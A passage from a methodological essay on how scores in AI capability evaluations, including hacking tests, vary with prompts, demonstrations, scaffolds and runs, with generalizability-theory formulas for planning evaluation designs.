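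In Ku's data, for example, a small model scored 53%, 60% and 70% with the three prompts on a single official test of 77 questions, a statistically significant difference. But on the 1,037 questions it scored 63%, 62% and 63%.

Polo and colleagues tested 15 open models on the 57 subjects of MMLU with 100 prompt templates. Within a subject, the best and worst templates typically differed by about ten points, though the standard deviation across templates was only about two points. Averaged over all subjects, the differences were small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template.

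If the scorer reads a current model's answers correctly, paraphrasing the prompt probably moves the model's average on a large general benchmark by about six points at most, and often by less than one. The effect might be larger on dangerous capability tests, because they often have few tasks and because rewording can turn a refusal into an attempt, which hardly ever happens with exam questions. The joint hacking exercise found no significant effect of the prompt, but its three prompts weren't equivalent, so it doesn't show whether paraphrasing matters more on these tests.

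Averaging scores over prompts also can't remove an error that all the prompts share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate lessons from classroom transcripts. They measured the ratings' errors against how much the pupils learned, then used generalizability theory to divide those errors among models, prompts, lessons and rating tasks. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. In a hacking test, ten paraphrased prompts that all leave out the same useful fact would likewise all fail.

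### Estimating the whole distribution with PromptEval

To measure how scores vary over 100 prompts, an evaluator could run every task with every prompt, but with 40 tasks that takes 4,000 runs. If she can do only 400, she can use PromptEval, a method that Polo and colleagues propose, to predict the other 3,600 results.

1. She spreads the runs evenly, so that each prompt meets four tasks and each task meets ten prompts.
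2. She fits a statistical model in which success depends on how helpful the prompt is (θ) and how hard the task is (β).
3. For each prompt, she predicts the 36 missing results and averages them with the four real ones.
4. She sorts the 100 estimated scores and reads off the quantiles, such as the score that 95% of the prompts don't exceed.

For prompt i and task j, the model in step 2 is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

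If a prompt succeeded on three of the four tasks it was tested on, its raw score would be 75%, a very unreliable estimate of its score on all 40 tasks. If its predicted success rates on the other 36 tasks average 32%, PromptEval's estimate is (3 + 36 × 0.32)/40, or 36%. These predictions use the other prompts' results to account for the difficulty of each task. Four results are still too few to estimate θ well, so the more accurate versions of the method also use features of the prompt's text, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its meaning.

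On MMLU, Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the quantiles of scores across 100 prompt templates from about twice as many results as one ordinary single-prompt evaluation produces.

The quantiles are more useful than the mean because each describes a different kind of user. Polo and colleagues interpret the 5th percentile as the result for a user who knows nothing about prompting, the median as typical performance, and the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could get. Suppose models A and B both average 40% and the threshold is 50%. If scores are normally distributed over prompts, with a standard deviation of 2 points for A and 8 for B, the 95th percentile is 43% for A and 53% for B. A skilled attacker would get a score above the threshold only with B, and an evaluator couldn't tell this from the means.

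The extreme quantiles are also the hardest to estimate. Polo and colleagues could often estimate the median accurately from 200 results, or two per template, but the 5th and 95th percentiles usually needed more. The equation has no term for how well a prompt suits a particular task. For example, a prompt that mentions a debugger may help only on tasks that call for one. The equation also treats a prompt's score as the average of one result per question. If an agent's runs vary a lot, the top quantile then includes prompts that scored well by chance, so the evaluator would do better to rank prompts by their predicted probabilities of success.

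The quantiles also describe only the prompts in the pool, and an attacker may write a better one. Reusing the best prompt from an earlier model doesn't solve this, because the best templates on MMLU mostly differed from model to model.

### Demonstrations vary in content, number and order

Unlike a paraphrase, a demonstration adds information to the prompt. The evaluator has to choose which examples to show, how many, and in what order, and each choice is a separate facet. Suppose she has ten worked hacking solutions and shows three. There are 120 possible sets, each with six possible orders, so she could write 720 different prompts. If she shows five, there are 30,240. If she tests only one set in one order, she can't tell whether a change in the score came from showing demonstrations at all or from those particular examples.

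The attacker chooses the number of examples, and each example uses tokens, so the evaluator should treat that number as a fixed factor, like a token budget. She can draw the sets of examples at random from the pool. Orders are nested within sets, since "easiest first" means a different sequence for each set. A design with three sets in two orders each, plus a prompt without demonstrations, needs only seven prompts, but it would give just a rough estimate of how much scores vary between sets.

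The order of examples in a prompt greatly affected the accuracy of early models. In 2022 Lu and colleagues showed that rearranging the same few examples could move a language model's accuracy from close to the best known to the level of random guessing. More recent results are mostly about the content and length of the examples and whether to show any, so it is less clear how much order affects reasoning models.

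Demonstrations often fail to help newer models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that on mathematics, even improved demonstrations gave strong models little or no advantage over the question alone. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in worlds with strange rules, DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 100% without demonstrations and between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from 89% to 67% on one set of rules when demonstrations were added. Evaluators who add demonstrations to bring out a model's full ability may therefore underestimate it.

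The length of the examples may be part of the reason. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that, on a standard set of mathematics problems, longer worked solutions generally raised the scores of base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. On harder problems, the examples could limit how long a model reasoned, so the developers left them out. But without examples, two other base models, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did much worse than the rest. A short worked attack might similarly hold back one hacking agent and help another, so the evaluator should test each model with and without demonstrations.

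### The τ-bench comparison

The evidence on agents is limited. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* includes a small customer-service test on the benchmark τ-bench, and one of the scaffolds tested was "few-shot", which shows the model a few demonstrations. These are the scores for the few-shot and plain tool-calling scaffolds on the 15 retail tasks.

| | Tool calling | Few-shot |
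|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 60.0% |

The gap between the two Claude models grew from 6.7 points to 20, or from one task to three. With only one run per task, chance could easily explain the change. When the researchers reran Sonnet with tool calling, it scored 86.7%. With that score, the gap would have been 20 points under both scaffolds. The comparison is very weak evidence of an interaction between models and demonstrations, but it is a reason to look for one in a larger test.

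### When demonstrations give away the answers

Few-shot demonstrations can also include examples from the test itself. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) spent about $1,000 running the few-shot scaffold on τ-bench's airline tasks, then discarded all of that scaffold's results after an automated analysis of the transcripts revealed test examples in the official demonstration file. The final scores alone would not have exposed the mistake.

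The known overlap is in the airline tasks, but Sonnet and Haiku were compared on retail tasks. None of the three models scored higher with demonstrations than with plain tool calling, so there is no sign that leaked answers helped them.

Evaluators who test hacking ability run the same risk, because players publish their solutions to capture-the-flag challenges and these are convenient to use as demonstrations. Before using one, the evaluator should compare it with every task in the test and remove it if it solves any of them, since it would give away the answer. If it solves a different challenge with the same kind of flaw, it teaches a method that an attacker could also look up. She can keep it if her claim covers attackers who would do so, as long as she also reports the score without it.

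## How much scores vary with the scaffold

The prompt, including any demonstrations, is what the model reads at the start of a run. After that, the scaffold controls what the model sees and what happens to its output. A long hacking task can take fifty steps or more, and a poor scaffold can make any of them fail.

### How a scaffold can make a solvable task fail

A language model remembers nothing between calls, so before each step the scaffold has to give it the instructions, the descriptions of the tools and a record of the run so far. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold eventually has to drop or summarise part of the record. If it drops the step where the model found a password, the model may waste the rest of the run looking for it again. Keeping everything also causes problems. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and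 colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of coding agents and found that a scaffold that simply added each step to the record often left the important details buried.

The scaffold also supplies the agent's tools. A missing debugger can make a task impossible, but extra tools don't always help. Zhang and colleagues cite the software company Vercel, whose agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when engineers cut its tools from 15 to 2.

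When the model writes a command, the scaffold has to find it in the text and run it. If the format is slightly wrong, one scaffold prompts the model to try again and another discards the command. If the command times out, the scaffold may retry it, show the model the error or end the run. In the coding logs, agents sometimes treated a failed command, or a test command that had run no tests, as useful evidence about their fix. A scaffold with extra checks flagged these cases, and the same models then corrected themselves.

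Finally, the scaffold determines when an agent stops. Some agents had a plausible fix but ran out of their 50 steps. Others submitted a fix that repaired the fault but broke something else, because the scaffold accepted the first answer without checking it.

Small scaffold faults add up over a long task. Suppose a model could solve a 50-step task every time, but the scaffold has a 1% chance at each step of losing something the model needs. The model then succeeds 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If the scaffold recovers from half of these faults, the success rate rises to 78%, even though the model is no better at hacking.

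### Ranking models and ranking systems

Hardy and colleagues measured how much the scaffold affects scores on public leaderboards. Their main data are 29,923 pass-or-fail results from nine agent benchmarks, with 54 models (counting the same model at different reasoning settings separately) and 13 scaffolds. None of the benchmarks measures a dangerous capability. Each has two or three scaffolds, usually one general-purpose and one or two built for that benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark.

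Each benchmark was analysed with a Bayesian logistic mixed model that included effects for the AI model, the task, the scaffold and their pairwise interactions. Few combinations of the three had repeated runs, so the analysis cannot separate the three-way interaction from chance. The variance shares for GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, show how the same data can rank systems almost perfectly but models badly.

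| Source of variation on GAIA | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Task | 28.0% |
| Scaffold | 19.4% |
| Model | 4.2% |
| Model × task | 10.2% |
| Model × scaffold | 7.9% |
| Task × scaffold | 3.6% |
| Three-way interaction and chance | 26.7% |

If the aim is to rank systems (each a model with its scaffold), the signal is the sum of the model, the scaffold and their interaction, 31.5%. The error is the 40.5% that depends on the choice of tasks, divided by GAIA's 165 tasks, or about 0.25%. The reliability is 31.5/31.75, or 0.99. If the aim is to rank models from a test with one scaffold, the signal is the model's 4.2% alone. The 7.9% for the interaction between model and scaffold now counts as error, and adding tasks doesn't reduce it. The reliability falls to about 4.2/12.3, or 0.34.

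The next table gives Hardy and colleagues' reliability estimates for all nine benchmarks. The estimates are posterior medians, so the GAIA figures differ slightly from this hand calculation. The published variance shares fit the model figures only if each test uses a single scaffold.

| Benchmark | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (web browsing) | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
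| AssistantBench (web research) | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
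| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |

Reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. A buyer can therefore learn from a leaderboard which product does best on the leaderboard's tasks without learning which model would do best in a different scaffold.

Some of the lower figures rest on very little data. USACO has 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 pairings, so just one model ran with both scaffolds, and the prior must largely determine the 0.375. Even on GAIA, two scaffolds are too few to show much about scaffolds in general. When Hardy and colleagues repeated the analysis without priors, the scaffold's share fell from 19.4% to 2.9%. But the two reliabilities hardly change with the second set of shares, coming to 0.98 for systems and 0.32 for models, because the scaffold's main effect doesn't enter the ranking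 of models and the task-related error is tiny in both cases.

A threshold decision needs absolute scores, but Hardy and colleagues found that on several benchmarks the reliability of these scores stayed near zero however many tasks they added. They advise against relying on absolute scores from these leaderboards at all.

### Agreement between scaffolds

Suppose two evaluators test the same models on the same tasks, each with a different scaffold. Hardy and colleagues define inter-scaffold reliability to measure how far the two rankings would agree:

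$$\rho_{ss'} = \frac{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mt}/n_t}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mt}/n_t + \sigma^2_{ms} + \sigma^2_{mts,e}/n_t}$$

The interaction between model and task is in the numerator because both evaluators use the same tasks. If those tasks happen to suit one model, that model benefits in both rankings.

The estimated agreement between rankings made with different scaffolds ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. At 0.151, a ranking made with one scaffold would be almost useless for predicting the ranking made with another. But the 95% interval for that estimate is 0.004 to 0.577, so the true agreement could also be moderate. The interval for CORE-Bench Hard is 0.631 to 0.947.

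Agreement between scaffolds can be low because the models are about equally good, even if the scaffolds aren't erratic. In that case σ²ₘ is small, and the order can reverse if one model does even slightly better with one scaffold. An evaluator should therefore expect less agreement between scaffolds when comparing a new model with a close predecessor than when comparing it with a model from three years ago.

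Scaffolds also change which tasks a model solves. Hardy and colleagues pooled all nine benchmarks and estimated an 84% probability that success on a particular task depends more on the scaffold than on the model. For example, two scaffolds could each give a model 30% on a hacking test, one through attacks on websites and the other through attacks on encryption, and an evaluator who looked only at the average would miss half of the tasks the model can solve.

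### More tasks or more benchmarks

Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097. That largest gain would be on τ-bench Airline, while Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, would gain only 0.005. More tasks do not change how well each model fits the scaffold, and the next section works out how much this limits reliability. With one scaffold, reliability could exceed 0.75 only on CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode.

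Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks helps more. It raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, because a model's advantage on one benchmark partly cancels its disadvantage on another. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000. Running only 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost about $8,144, or 83% less, and still give a reliability of about 0.71. A smaller analysis of 13 benchmarks from another collection, the Harbor Index, showed the same pattern.

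The pooled rankings also matched four outside benchmarks better than a simple average of scores did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46. However, each comparison had only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four differences was statistically clear. Hardy and colleagues also found that removing CORE-Bench Hard reduced the pooled result's reliability more than removing any other benchmark did, mainly because its own specialist scaffold separates the models so well.

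The pooled figure of 0.75, however, applies to ability across many kinds of agent work, and a model could rank in the middle on that scale while being unusually good at hacking. An evaluator could pool several hacking benchmarks to support a claim about hacking, but the gain might not be as large, because those benchmarks would have more in common with one another than web browsing has with customer service.

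### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace (2026) tested five models with each of three scaffolds in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, a controlled experiment with preregistered hypotheses. ReAct, the baseline, lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. Planner-Actor-Rater has the same model play three roles, one of which reviews the work so far. The third scaffold makes the model write a complete plan without tools and then carry it out. Each model had three attempts at 53 questions from GAIA's Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2.

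The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. An error in Anthropic's web-fetching service stopped many of the Claude runs, so the results depend on whether those runs count as failures.

| | Level 1, stopped runs excluded | Level 2, stopped runs excluded | Level 2, stopped runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
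| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap is 28 points, between Opus's 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater and its 56% with ReAct. These scores exclude runs stopped by an error, and counting those runs as failures halves the gap. A stopped run isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability, but excluding such runs may also distort the comparison. The error occurred mainly when Opus and Sonnet used the two planning scaffolds, so the questions left for those scaffolds may need less of the web.

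The scaffolds also differed in their tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, one planning scaffold raised Opus's log-odds of success by 1.20 over ReAct and the other by 1.29. Nearly all of Opus's gap is therefore between ReAct and the other two, and we can't tell how much of it comes from planning and how much from the tools. The comparison between the two planning scaffolds is easier to interpret because they had the same tools, and the difference is clearest for Haiku. On Level 1, Haiku scored only 22.6% when it had to plan everything first, well below its score with Planner-Actor-Rater.

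The gap between scaffolds didn't reliably shrink with capability, although Starace had expected better models to depend less on the scaffold. It shrinks from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus on Level 1, but Opus has the largest gap of all on Level 2. A test for interaction gave clear evidence that scaffolds don't affect all five models equally. On Level 2, with stopped runs excluded, Planner-Actor-Rater beat ReAct by 19 to 28 points for the three Claude models, but by only 6 for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a scaffold that worked well for one company's model will work well for another's.

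The smallest gaps may be due to chance. If runs vary as much as they do in the invented hacking pilot, three identical scaffolds would differ by about four points on Level 1 and three on Level 2. The Level 1 gaps for Opus and GPT-5.5 are about that size.

Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, and 15 of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete. Starace also turned off reasoning mode for all the models to control costs, which was not part of the original plan. A model that plans in its own reasoning might gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan, so the gaps between scaffolds could differ for models as people normally use them.

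### When a small average hides a large interaction

*Safety Under Scaffolding* reports in its October 2026 version that the scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. These figures do not necessarily contradict the results above, because the study measured safety behaviour rather than dangerous capability. Its four benchmarks test for biased answers, false answers, wrong decisions about when to refuse, and sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion), and a model could do well on all four and still be able to break into a network.

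Six models answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers. The average share of safe answers was 75.9% for direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with a second copy of the model as critic, and 68.6% with map-reduce. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has separate calls answer them, and then combines the answers.

The scaffold lowers the average score by seven points but accounts for less than 0.5% of the variance. The variance between the four averages is about 0.0009, while a safe-or-unsafe result with an average of 74% has a total variance of about 0.19. This share describes single answers, most of which vary because some questions are harder than others. That variation averages out over hundreds of questions, but the seven-point drop remains, so a scaffold with a small share of the variance can still push a score across a threshold.

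The average also hides opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An evaluator who assumed from the average that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy would be wrong by about 17 points for Opus. If the study had included only these two models, the average change would have been +1 point. The scaffold's main effect would then be half a point either side of the mean (a variance of 0.25 squared points), and the interaction between scaffold and model would be 8.9 points either side (a variance of about 79). The difference between the two variances is smaller for the full set of models, because these two are the extremes.

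Part of the scaffold's effect may come from the format of the questions. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when map-reduce splits a question, the separate calls usually don't include the answer options. In a further experiment, five models answered matched questions with and without options. Removing the options raised measured safety by 4.8 points on the bias questions, 5.7 on TruthfulQA (the test for false answers) and 19.6 on sycophancy. It lowered scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, by 9.2 points. An AI judge scored the open answers and a program scored the multiple-choice ones, so these shifts combine the effects of format and scoring.

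Losing the options can't be the whole explanation, because open questions raised TruthfulQA scores, but map-reduce lowered them by 19.3 points. The final map-reduce call has to match free-form answers to options that were missing from the other calls, and it may often match them wrongly. Something similar could happen in a hacking test if a scaffold splits an attack among several agents and leaves out a detail that one of them needs.

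The other two scaffolds may also have had small average effects because the test gave them few ways to affect the answers. Each question required a single answer, and the ReAct version offered only a calculator, a text search and a notepad. Models used a tool in about a quarter of the runs. When a model has to operate a computer for an hour, the scaffold can help or harm its performance at many more points.

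*Safety Under Scaffolding* also reports a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 for a composite safety score over the four benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. A coefficient of 0 would mean that the composite doesn't measure lasting differences between models at all, while one near 0.879 would mean that it ranks them well. Because the data are consistent with both, the composite is a poor basis for a release decision.

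### Whether scaffolds matter more than models

Zhang and colleagues make the strongest claim about scaffolds, that on long tasks the variance between scaffolds is often at least as large as the variance between models of similar ability. They argue on theoretical grounds that a model receives only the information its scaffold passes on, so recovery from errors depends on the scaffold, and a better model can't make up for a scaffold that leaves out the error.

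Zhang and colleagues cite public results from SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard software tasks, on which six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% with one standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with that scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own. Public comparisons can't show which part of the scaffold helped, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a crossed experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The scores below are averages of two runs.

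| | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The improved scaffold summarises old steps, offers fewer tools and retries failed commands. The full scaffold also checks the model's work and can return to an earlier state. On average, the variance in scores across scaffolds for one model was 7.8 times the variance across models for one scaffold.

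Both of those variances include the interaction between scaffold and model. Separating it out gives about 16.7 squared points for scaffolds, 0.6 for models and 1.8 for the interaction. Most of the variation is therefore a main effect of the scaffold, because the better scaffolds helped every model. In the sycophancy result, by contrast, the scaffold helped one model and hurt another.

The choice of models and scaffolds explains much of the ratio of 7.8. Zhang and colleagues picked three models because their scores on a coding leaderboard were almost equal, so the variance between models was small. They also made the minimal scaffold deliberately bare, with no retries or checks. Without the minimal scaffold, the ratio falls to between 3 and 5, depending on the variance formula. Scaffolds still affect scores more than models do in this grid, but the exact ratio is weak evidence about other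 models or scaffolds.

They also count six reversals in the ranking of two models across nine comparisons. Three depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 runs. The two runs of each combination never differed by more than one point, which is surprisingly consistent. In the 60,000-run study by Bjarnason and colleagues, scores on 500 tasks typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which implies that two runs of 100 tasks would usually differ by about four points. The repeats may therefore understate how much chance affects these scores.

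The other studies give the position mixed support. In the pooled analysis by Hardy and colleagues, models account for about 3% of the variance and scaffolds for 4%, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell which is larger. In Starace's experiment, Level 1 scores with the plan-first scaffold ran from 22.6% for Haiku to 84.9% for GPT-5.5. This 62-point difference between models is more than twice the largest gap between scaffolds. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the five models that took all four benchmarks scored between 67.0% and 85.2% on direct questions, a wider range than that of the scaffold averages.

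Zhang and colleagues could answer that both cases fall outside their claim, because Haiku is a much weaker model and the safety questions are short, but that reply makes the claim hard to refute. Whenever scores vary more between models than between scaffolds, a defender can say that the models weren't comparable, and the usual evidence that models are comparable is a similar score with some scaffold. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the field still lacks a test of comparability that doesn't depend on scaffolds. The theoretical argument is also too strong. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored within six points of its best result with every scaffold, so some models evidently perform well with a plain one.

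For a threshold decision, the important quantity is how much a single model's score changes with the scaffold. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, switching from the minimal to the full scaffold raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points. If the threshold is 60%, all three models score below it with the minimal scaffold and above it with the full one.

### A vendor's comparison on hacking challenges

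All four of these studies use proxies. The security company Alias Robotics compared scaffolds, including some it develops, on hacking itself. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran the company's mid-range model, alias2-mini, once on each of 33 Cybench challenges with each of five scaffolds.

| Scaffold | Challenges solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
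| Claude Code | 15 of 33 | $5,122 |
| Codex | 15 of 33 | $1,713 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 of 33 | $970 |
| GCAI | 10 of 33 | $1,279 |
| CAI | 7 of 33 | $727 |

The same model scored 45% with the best scaffolds and 21% with the worst. Some of that difference is probably real. According to the paper's tables, the model solved nine challenges with Claude Code that it missed with CAI, and only one with CAI that it missed with Claude Code. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. But this pair has the widest gap of the ten possible pairs among five scaffolds, so the 2% figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

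With one run per combination, the results can't show whether a scaffold suits a particular challenge or the model just got lucky. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that the scaffolds complement one another, because among the main scaffolds, the model solved one challenge only with Claude Code, one only with Codex and one only with CAI. When they reran four of the scaffolds side by side, the model failed the challenge it had solved only with Codex and solved another that it had failed with every scaffold before. Their text and tables are also inconsistent about which scaffolds had unique successes.

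Four scaffolds together solved 17 challenges, two more than the best one alone. But using four scaffolds also means making four attempts, and in the joint hacking exercise many challenges were solved in some attempts and not in others. The fair comparison would be four runs with Claude Code or Codex, which might also have solved 17. The total rose to 19 when the scaffolds could share notes while they worked, but this was also a single set of runs.

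Alias Robotics chose a mid-range model because a stronger one would solve most of the easier challenges with any scaffold, which would hide the differences between scaffolds. But developers set thresholds for their strongest models, and the GAIA results don't clearly show whether the gap would be smaller with those models. To separate the scaffold's effect from chance, an evaluator would need to repeat every combination with the model under review. The five sets of single runs cost about $9,800, so three runs of each would cost nearly $30,000.

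## Working out how many tasks, prompts, scaffolds and runs are needed

A design projection divides each variance component from the pilot study by the number of levels that the planned score averages over. For one model tested on $n_t$ tasks with $n_p$ prompts and $n_s$ scaffolds, with $n_r$ runs of every combination, the absolute error variance is

$$\sigma^2(\bar X)=\frac{\sigma^2_t}{n_t}+\frac{\sigma^2_p}{n_p}+\frac{\sigma^2_s}{n_s}+\frac{\sigma^2_{tp}}{n_tn_p}+\frac{\sigma^2_{ts}}{n_tn_s}+\frac{\sigma^2_{ps}}{n_pn_s}+\frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_tn_pn_sn_r}$$

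The formula divides the variance from an interaction by the number of combinations. With 40 tasks and four scaffolds, it divides the task-by-scaffold variance by 160, because pairings with unusually high scores partly offset those with unusually low ones. The square root of the formula's total is the standard error of the model's mean score.

The table applies the formula to the components from the invented hacking pilot. It uses squared percentage points, so the task component of 0.090 becomes 900.

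| Term | 40 tasks, 1 prompt, 1 scaffold, 5 runs | 400 tasks, 1 prompt, 1 scaffold, 5 runs | 40 tasks, 3 prompts, 4 scaffolds, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 900/40 = 22.5 | 900/400 = 2.25 | 900/40 = 22.5 |
| Prompt | 10/1 = 10 | 10/1 = 10 | 10/3 = 3.3 |
| Scaffold | 60/1 = 60 | 60/1 = 60 | 60/4 = 15 |
| Task × prompt | 60/40 = 1.5 | 60/400 = 0.15 | 60/120 = 0.5 |
| Task × scaffold | 200/40 = 5 | 200/400 = 0.5 | 200/160 = 1.3 |
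| Prompt × scaffold | 10/1 = 10 | 10/1 = 10 | 10/12 = 0.8 |
| Runs | 860/200 = 4.3 | 860/2,000 = 0.43 | 860/480 = 1.8 |
| Error variance | 113.3 | 83.3 | 45.2 |
| Standard error | 10.6 points (0.106) | 9.1 points (0.091) | 6.7 points (0.067) |

Increasing the number of tasks tenfold and the number of runs from 200 to 2,000 reduces the standard error by only 1.5 points. Spreading 480 runs across three prompts and four scaffolds reduces it by almost 4 points. With all 480 runs on one prompt and one scaffold, the standard error would be 10.5 points.

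Without a pilot, she would probably report a much smaller standard error. Treating the 200 runs in the first design as independent gives √(0.3 × 0.7/200), or 0.032. But runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as draws from a larger population, so the unit to count is the question rather than the run. The spread of the 40 task averages gives a standard error of 0.058.

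Grouping the runs by task still underestimates the variance, because it misses 80 of the 113 squared points. If the only scaffold lowers every task's success rate by eight points, the task averages are no further apart than before, so their spread doesn't reveal the drop. The 95% margin around the score of 30% is about 6 points if she treats the runs as independent, 11 if she groups them by task, and 21 if she includes every component of the variance.

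### The limit on adding tasks

As the number of tasks grows, every term with $n_t$ in its denominator shrinks towards zero. What remains is

$$L=\frac{\sigma^2_p}{n_p}+\frac{\sigma^2_s}{n_s}+\frac{\sigma^2_{ps}}{n_pn_s}$$

With one prompt and one scaffold, L is 10 + 60 + 10 = 80 squared points, so the standard error would be 8.9 points (0.089) even with unlimited tasks. Rankings on agent leaderboards have a similar limit from the interaction between model and scaffold.

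To find the number of tasks needed for a target standard error T, the evaluator rearranges the projection formula:

$$n_t=\frac{\sigma^2_t+\sigma^2_{tp}/n_p+\sigma^2_{ts}/n_s+\sigma^2_e/(n_pn_sn_r)}{T^2-L}$$

In the example, the numerator is 1,332 with five runs per task. Getting the standard error down to 10 points takes 67 tasks, 9.5 points takes 130, and 9 points takes 1,332. For 8.9 points the denominator is negative, so no number of tasks is enough.

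### When the 40 tasks are the whole domain

Suppose a company wants to know only whether a model could break into the company's own 40 servers. The tasks are then the whole domain instead of a sample from it, and the task term of 22.5 disappears. The standard error falls from 10.6 to 9.5 points with one prompt and one scaffold, and from 6.7 to 4.8 with three prompts and four scaffolds.

The interactions with tasks stay in the formula because different scaffolds might work better on different servers among the 40. If the claim also covers only one prompt and one scaffold, only the run term of 4.3 remains, and the standard error is 2 points, the same as for NIST's benchmark accuracy.

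### Rotating the prompts

A pilot needs crossed conditions to separate the interactions, but the main evaluation can use far fewer runs. Crossing 40 tasks with four prompts and four scaffolds takes 640 runs. The evaluator could instead run each task once with each scaffold and rotate the prompts, which takes 160 runs. Task 1 would get prompts 1, 2, 3 and 4 with scaffolds 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively, task 2 would get prompts 2, 3, 4 and 1, and so on.

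This design takes 160 runs. Every prompt still appears equally often with every scaffold, so the main effects average out as well as they do in the crossed design. The error variance is 47.6 squared points, which gives a standard error of 6.9 points, compared with 10.6 points for the original design, which used 200 runs.

### The cheapest design that reaches a target

The rotated design needs few runs, but it needs three new scaffolds, which take engineering time to build. Suppose a new scaffold costs $8,000 to build, a new task costs $500 to write and check, a run costs $20 in tokens, and rewording a prompt is free. The evaluator already has 40 tasks and one scaffold, and she wants a standard error of at most 7 points. For each number of scaffolds, she finds the smallest number of tasks that meets the target and adds up the cost. For the table, she rotates four prompts, runs each task once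 with each scaffold, and keeps the number of tasks a multiple of four so that the rotation balances.

| Scaffolds | Tasks needed | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No number is enough | – | – |
| 2 | 96 | 192 | $39,840 |
| 3 | 52 | 156 | $25,120 |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | $27,200 |
| 5 | 36 | 180 | $35,600 |

The design with three scaffolds is cheapest at these prices. If a new task cost more than about $670, the design with four scaffolds would be cheaper because it requires no new tasks.

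A short rule gives nearly the same answer without a table. If a facet has component V and n levels, adding one more level lowers the error variance by about V/n². If each level costs c, the reduction per dollar is V/(cn²). In the cheapest design, a dollar spent on any facet buys the same reduction, so n should be proportional to √(V/c). For tasks and scaffolds, this gives

$$\frac{n_t}{n_s}=\sqrt{\frac{900/500}{60/8{,}000}}\approx 15.5$$

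The cheapest design in the table has about 17 tasks per scaffold. The rule ignores interactions and the cost of runs, but it is a good starting point.

By the same reasoning, the best number of runs per task with one prompt and one scaffold is √(500/20 × 860/1,160), or about four, because a new task costs as much as 25 runs. If the evaluator had a large stock of finished tasks, she would do better to run each once and use more of them.

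### How uncertainty in the pilot carries over

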